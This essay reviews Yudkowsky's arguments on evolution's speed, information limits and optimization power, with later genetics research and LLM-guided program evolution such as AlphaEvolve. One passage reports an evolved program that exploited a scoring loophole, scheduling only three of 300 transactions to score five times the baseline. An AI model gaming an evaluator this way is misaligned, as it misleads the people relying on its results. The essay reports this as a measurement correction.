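If many genes affect a trait, the population can adapt before any of their alleles reaches fixation. In the simulations of *Polygenic Adaptation to an Environmental Shift*, the best value of a trait suddenly changes, and selection favours every allele that moves the trait toward the new value. As the population's average approaches that value, each allele's advantage shrinks. Some alleles then reach fixation long after the population has adapted, so the time to fixation greatly overstates the time to adapt.

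DNA from ancient skeletons lets geneticists measure some of this in people. In 2020, Joachim Burger and colleagues studied 14 people who died in a battle in northern Germany about 3,200 years ago. Few of them had the allele that lets most northern European adults digest milk. By comparing them with later populations, the team estimated a selection coefficient of 0.06 for the allele, twice the value that Yudkowsky calls large for a single mutation. Yet after about 120 generations, the allele is still far from universal in Europe.

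In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 living people. They searched the whole genome and found 347 places where selection had very probably changed allele frequencies. One allele that raises the risk of coeliac disease went from almost zero to about 20% in 4,000 years. These results support Yudkowsky on how long fixation takes, but they don't fit the idea that evolution works on one allele at a time.

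### The 25-megabyte limit

Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), begins with a limit on how much information selection can add. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which is three halvings, or 3 bits. Yudkowsky put mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, divided among all the genes under selection in the whole population.

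He then asked how much information selection could protect from copying errors, using a principle known as "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as they arise. A severe mutation kills its first carrier. One that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death. Either way, removing each new mutation takes about one death, so maintaining an unimportant gene takes as many deaths as maintaining a vital one.

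With an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per letter, a genome with 10⁸ meaningful letters acquires about one harmful mutation each time it is copied. Yudkowsky concluded that 1 bit of selection couldn't support more meaningful letters than this. DNA has four letters, so each takes 2 bits to specify, and 10⁸ letters come to 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so nearly all of it would have to be junk.

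Commenters raised many objections, and one cited a paper by the physicist David MacKay that seemed to contradict the result. Yudkowsky wrote a short simulation to check, and it didn't produce the limit he expected. Another commenter, Wei Dai, rewrote the program to run faster and tried a range of mutation rates on a population of 1,000 with 1,000 genetic sites. Halving the mutation rate quadrupled the number of sites that selection could maintain, as long as the genome had enough sites. By Yudkowsky's argument, the number should only have doubled.

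A LessWrong summary explains the mistake. Even if each mutation causes one death, a death can remove many mutations, because the individuals that die tend to have more of them than average. Suppose the average animal has 10,000 slightly harmful mutations. Random mating and recombination make individuals differ from that average by about 100, the square root of 10,000. If the worse half of the population fails to breed, the average falls by about 80. Selection can therefore cancel about 80 new mutations per animal each generation, whereas Yudkowsky had allowed for about one.

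A genome with G meaningful letters and an error rate of μ acquires μG mutations per generation, while selection can remove a number proportional to √G. The two balance when G is about 1/μ², which is the new scaling. For humans that is 10¹⁶ letters, millions of times the size of the genome, so the calculation no longer sets a useful limit.

Biologists already knew about this effect. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011) gives the maximum as 1/μ for asexual organisms and up to 1/μ² for sexual ones with free recombination. The higher figure is a best case because it requires selection to rank every individual and remove exactly the worse half, and real selection is much less precise.

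Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the post and asked readers not to cite his calculation. He still thought biologists had good reasons to believe in some limit. The post isn't in the book, although the book's version of *Evolutions Are Stupid* still ends with a promise of more "mathematical bounds on evolution". The two fixation formulas don't depend on the failed argument.

### How many bits per generation?

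Robert Worden proposed the limit of a few bits per generation in 1995. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates it as log₂(n/2) bits, where n is the number of offspring per pair. He counts only information that shows in the organism. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained 1 bit. He argued that sexual reproduction doesn't change the limit, though he admits his proof wasn't rigorous.

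MacKay reached a different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G good or bad bits, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains about 1 bit per generation without recombination. Recombination raises this to about √G, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's limit failed, so a genome of 10⁸ bits could gain 10,000 bits in a generation.

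Worden replies that fitness isn't a simple sum like this. A protein with half the right letters isn't half as useful, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme is missing. He says fitness should be at least a product of many terms, so that a zero in any term makes the total zero. In his example, a new organ requires 40 bits and evolves in ten stages, each taking about 130 generations to reach half the population. That is 0.03 bits per generation, and he can't see how sex would speed it up.

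He is right that genes interact far more than MacKay's model allows. But multiplying their effects doesn't by itself justify the low limit, because selection in MacKay's model depends only on how individuals rank, and a product of many small effects can rank them in the same order as a sum. The organ example doesn't justify the limit either, because it follows one adaptation through its stages and doesn't show how many others could be spreading at the same time.

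Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) derive a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection changes the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes, compared with mutation and chance alone. They prove that the gain per generation can't exceed the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. This limit is higher than the early ones by a factor of the population size.

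The difference comes from weak selection. A new mutation in a population of 100 has a 1% chance of fixation if it has no effect. Selection could make fixation certain by letting only the one carrier breed. This yields 6.6 bits but requires 6.6 units of fitness variation, because most of the selection goes into making the allele spread quickly. Weak selection that raises the chance slightly above 1% can yield up to 100 bits per unit of fitness variation. The early limits came from models without chance, which in effect assumed strong selection.

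Weak selection spread over many genes can therefore store a lot of information with little selection overall. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 genetic sites, each with a useful version that raised fitness by 1%. Each site stayed close to what chance would produce and held only about 0.09 bits, but together the sites held 88 bits. Their effects on fitness multiply, as Worden required, but the simulation leaves out the stronger interactions he describes.

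For a population with an effective size of 10,000, roughly that of human ancestors, Hledík and colleagues' limit would allow about 600 bits per generation with only modest variation in fitness. Over a million generations, this would total a tenth of the information that the human genome could hold. They think it unlikely that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and some would have reversed earlier gains. They give no general limit on how much information selection can maintain, which is what the 25-megabyte figure is about.

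Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, call it naive to estimate that information by counting the letters selection now preserves, because a letter can matter now without selection having chosen it. They note that selection acts against changes in at least 7% of the human genome, which comes to at least 49 megabytes at 2 bits per letter.

Their example is a model in which the effect of every letter depends on all the others. A genome of 5 million random letters evolves until no single change can improve it, which takes only about 17 useful mutations. Any change then does harm, so counting two bits for each letter gives 10 million bits, although selection never altered almost all of the letters. Real genomes lie between this extreme and MacKay's model, so the count doesn't show how much information selection has put into them.

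The count is still a fair test of Yudkowsky's limit, because he defined a meaningful letter as one whose change reduces fitness. Seven per cent of the genome is about 200 million such letters, twice his maximum. His inputs were so rough that a twofold difference doesn't refute the limit by itself, but it gives no reason to accept the limit again.

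## Comparing evolution with other optimizers

In *Evolutions Are Stupid*, Yudkowsky compares natural selection with a human programmer, who can design a new mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. If selection added the parts one after another and each took a thousand generations, it would need 100,000 generations.

He credits the programmer with several abilities that selection lacks:

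- designing a part now because a part planned for later will need it
- changing several interdependent parts at once
- learning from a single test
- finding the part that causes a problem and thinking about it abstractly
- choosing which changes are worth trying, instead of waiting for a random mutation
- posting the result online, where other programmers can copy it

Yudkowsky admits that he can't explain how brains do this.

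A good idea can spread much faster in a market than a gene can through evolution. A business with high returns attracts investors and imitators, so the idea's spread isn't limited by its inventor's own profits. A gene spreads only through its carriers' extra offspring, which Yudkowsky compares to Henry Ford building one car, selling it, buying the parts for 1.01 more cars, and repeating this until he reached a million.

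He adds that evolutions have invented a freely rotating wheel only three times. When a reader asked, he named ATP synthase, which makes the cell's chemical fuel, and the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail, but had forgotten the third. The small number is weak evidence that evolutions are bad at inventing wheels, because a wheel may rarely have been useful. Legs work better on rough ground, and a large living wheel would need a blood supply across a rotating joint.

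The comparison also favors the programmer a little, because the afternoon doesn't include years of education or the work of the people who built the computers and programming languages. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of point in 2008, when he wrote that a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science". But he dates the serious accumulation of knowledge to about four hundred years ago, so human design looks very fast even when all that preparation is included.

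### Blind search when trials are cheap

Yudkowsky says competitors would quickly beat anyone who made random changes to their plans and waited 768 rounds of testing for a 3% improvement. In the comments on the original post, Doug S. replied that this might be worth doing if each round were cheap enough. Another commenter, Cyan, thought evolutionary methods could do best where people know too little to reason their way to a design.

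Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate designs, change them at random and retain the ones that score best. Yudkowsky thought they were fine for adjusting a single shape to meet many criteria, or for finding programs of about 37 lines with a clear test of success. He said they failed at anything larger because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. He also said plain hill-climbing, which repeatedly tries to improve the current best candidate, usually did as well as methods that imitate sexual reproduction.

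Researchers have since replaced the random mutations with a language model. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe. It repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a program to improve from a database, along with other programs that did well.
2. A language model reads them and their scores, and proposes an edit.
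3. An automatic evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The new program and its score go into the database.

AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code using thousands of samples from a language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved 10 to 20 lines using millions of samples. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best method of that type had needed 49. AlphaEvolve developed the search program behind the matrix results in 15 mutations.

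These programs are much larger than the ones Yudkowsky thought genetic algorithms could handle, but the mutations are no longer random. A language model can change several parts together and pick a promising edit, which are two of the abilities on his list. AlphaEvolve also does better with better language models. The commenters were therefore right that selection is useful when trials take few resources, and Yudkowsky seems right that random mutation is a poor source of complex designs.

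Software also avoids Henry Ford's problem, since the system can reuse a good program immediately. In *Toward Quantum Software Automation* (2026), 100 rounds of this kind of search found three improvements to a program that corrects errors in quantum computing. They reduced its running time by up to 19.9%.

It is harder to tell how much selection contributes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary methods with independent sampling, in which the same model writes thousands of programs from the task description alone and the best one is kept. One evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as one independent sample, because its prompt included earlier programs. When both sides had equal tokens, evolution won 11 of 15 comparisons by 5% or less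 and narrowly lost one. It won the other three by 23% to 28%, all on the Heilbronn problem, in which the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible.

The largest correction came from excluding programs that exploited a loophole in the scoring. One task was to schedule 300 transactions, and the best evolved program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. Without such programs, evolution's average lead over sampling was 9% for equal numbers of proposals and 7% for equal tokens, so the difference in token use explains only a small part of the lead. These figures may be underestimates, since evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly stopped improving.

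*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a better result for evolution, on programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. But the test gave both methods the same number of proposals without matching their tokens, so evolution probably had a larger token budget. Many developers don't make even this comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

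*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The final best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, and most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edit was adjusting a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to help.

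Researchers disagree about how far LLM-guided program evolution can get from its starting point. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes it as a "local refiner" that needs a good initial design, while Novikov and colleagues report candidates very different from their starting ones. Yudkowsky's remark about hill-climbing has held up fairly well. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports strong results from a deliberately simple method that samples edits to the best program so far.

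### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a common scale for such comparisons in *Optimization* (2008). Rank every possible outcome by the preferences of the process, and find the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its optimization power is then:

Power in bits = log₂(1 / fraction of outcomes at least as good)

A one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits. For natural selection, "better" means roughly "better at reproducing".

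For example, a lock with 30 switches, each up or down, has 2³⁰ possible settings, or about 1.07 billion. If only one setting opens the lock, opening it counts as 30 bits, however it happens.

Random search needs about 1.07 billion tries on average. Step-by-step selection averages about 100 tries if the lock displays how many switches are right and 15 of the 30 start out wrong. You flip a random switch on each try and keep the change if the number goes up. When k switches are wrong, the chance of a useful flip is k/30, so the average wait is 30/k tries, and the total is 30 × (1/15 + 1/14 + … + 1). A planner who has the wiring diagram can work out the right setting and needs only one try.

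| Method | Bits | Average tries | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.00000003 |
| Step-by-step selection | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Planning | 30 | 1 | 30 |

Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and defined intelligence as efficient optimization. By this measure he called evolution stupid, because human engineers use far less time and material, even though they still can't build a butterfly.

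But the result depends on what counts as a resource. If studying the wiring diagram takes as much effort as 59 tries, the planner achieves only 0.5 bits per unit of effort, not much more than selection. Selection also needs the display, because flipping one switch at a time is no better than guessing if the lock doesn't show partial success.

### Objections to the measure

One objection in the comments on *Optimization* and its sequel, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), was that the basic measure ignores the number of trials, so the best algorithm by that measure is usually one that checks every possibility. Dividing the measure by the resources used deals with this, but it doesn't produce a fixed ranking. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of three evolutionary methods changed with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst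 with a single run was the best with forty.

The score also depends on the set of possible outcomes. A commenter compared two tasks that each require 10 million bits of output. In one, neighbouring bits must differ, and in the other, the bits must encode a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, so it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The song counts for less because many songs would do, yet it is harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string is harder for a blind searcher, and only looks easy because people immediately see how to write a short program for it. His answer is consistent, but it means the number of bits doesn't measure how clever a process had to be.

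An optimizer's preferences can also distort its score. An AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can score no more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast structure around the Sun to make sure the coin is gone.

Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. The token comparison by Oved and colleagues shows how far difficulty and quality can differ. The best of 8,000 independent samples is worth about 13 bits relative to what the model normally writes, and each doubling of the number of samples adds one bit. When packing circles into a square, the last doubling improved the score by 0.00%, while the evolutionary methods finished 1% to 4% ahead. Sampling might need many more doublings to catch up, so this small lead in score could amount to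 many bits.

Yudkowsky also used the measure as evidence that an optimizer is present, since a highly optimized outcome would be very surprising without one. A commenter said this had the same flaw as the p-value in statistics, which is the probability of getting a result by chance that is at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. Without an optimizer, the chance of getting 10 bits or more is only 1 in 1,024, but an outcome of 10 bits is still evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done better. The commenter is right that we should compare how probable the actual outcome is with and without an optimizer. But the objection doesn't affect the measure when we already know which process was at work, as we do with natural selection.

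*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several attempts to improve the definition. It uses the probability of doing at least as well by default, if the optimizer does nothing, instead of counting outcomes equally. This requires choosing a default. A commenter noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and thought that finding the right default was basically the entire problem. The review also looks for a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another, but doesn't find a satisfactory one. In one version, doubling all the numbers that represent someone's preferences doubles the optimization power, although the preferences haven't changed.

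Other writers have tried to define optimization without measuring it in bits. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of states from many different starting points, despite disturbances. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes processes that can try out many options, such as evolution, from those that must act as they go, such as a guided missile. This distinction helps explain why counting tries is an awkward way to compare the planner with the other two methods in the lock example.

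### From evolution to self-improving AI

Yudkowsky uses the comparison in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (originally titled *Optimization and the Singularity*), where he distinguishes what a process designs from the process itself. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but its products rarely changed how selection works. The main exceptions, such as cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, were so important that biologists divide the history of life by them. People likewise improved their tools and sciences while their brains stayed much the same.

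In Yudkowsky's account, progress could speed up because each product made others possible, but the optimizer producing them worked at a nearly constant rate. An AI that could redesign itself would change this, because a better design would make it better at designing, so no part of the process would stay fixed.

Whether self-improvement leads to explosive growth depends on the size of each gain. If a program makes itself 10% better and each later redesign gains half as much as the one before, the total gain levels off at a little over 20%. If each gain is larger than the last, improvement speeds up. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that steady progress would require exponentially more effort, but he argued that selection exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and didn't seem to need exponentially more time for each step toward human intelligence. That is some evidence about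 how brains respond to outside selection, but only indirect evidence about what a mind could gain by redesigning itself. He acknowledged that such analogies support qualitative predictions at best.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope criticizes the related argument that AI abilities will jump suddenly during training, as human abilities did once evolution had produced our brains. Pope thinks the human jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. A human brain that updates twice a second goes through about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Pope estimates that even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI training doesn't lose learning on this scale, so Pope sees no comparable source of sudden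 progress.

Yudkowsky had made the same observation about cats. Pope's argument also does not refute Yudkowsky's main concern, since Pope accepts that AI systems doing AI research could produce a feedback loop and fast progress. Pope expects this progress to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study through experiments.

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines another inference from evolution, that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. They point out that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Our existence therefore can't show that intelligence was easy to evolve.

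The same problem affects Yudkowsky's claim about our ancestors, because a lineage that got stuck would not have produced anyone to write about it. But Shulman and Bostrom find evidence that limits how lucky we could have been. Crows and octopuses evolved fairly sophisticated abilities separately from us. A model of the timing also suggests that at most one extremely improbable step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They conclude that this evidence weakens the objection at least moderately, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

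They also estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. Simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. They thought engineers could greatly reduce this by selecting only for intelligence, but couldn't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. AlphaEvolve avoids most of this computation because it starts with a model that has already learned from human writing.

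Such systems have begun to work on the process that designs them. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of the language model it runs on, though by only about 1%, according to Google. EvoX, a system from 2026, changes its own rule for selecting programs while it runs. Oved and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve, which has no such feature, using equal numbers of tokens. Measured relative to independent sampling, EvoX's results were 1 to 6 percentage points better on four of five tasks and tied on the fifth. Other differences between the two systems may explain part of this gap.

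These gains are modest, but EvoX changes only the search rule. The language model that writes the programs stays fixed, as the human brain does in Yudkowsky's history, so the comparison can't show how much an AI would gain by redesigning the model as well.
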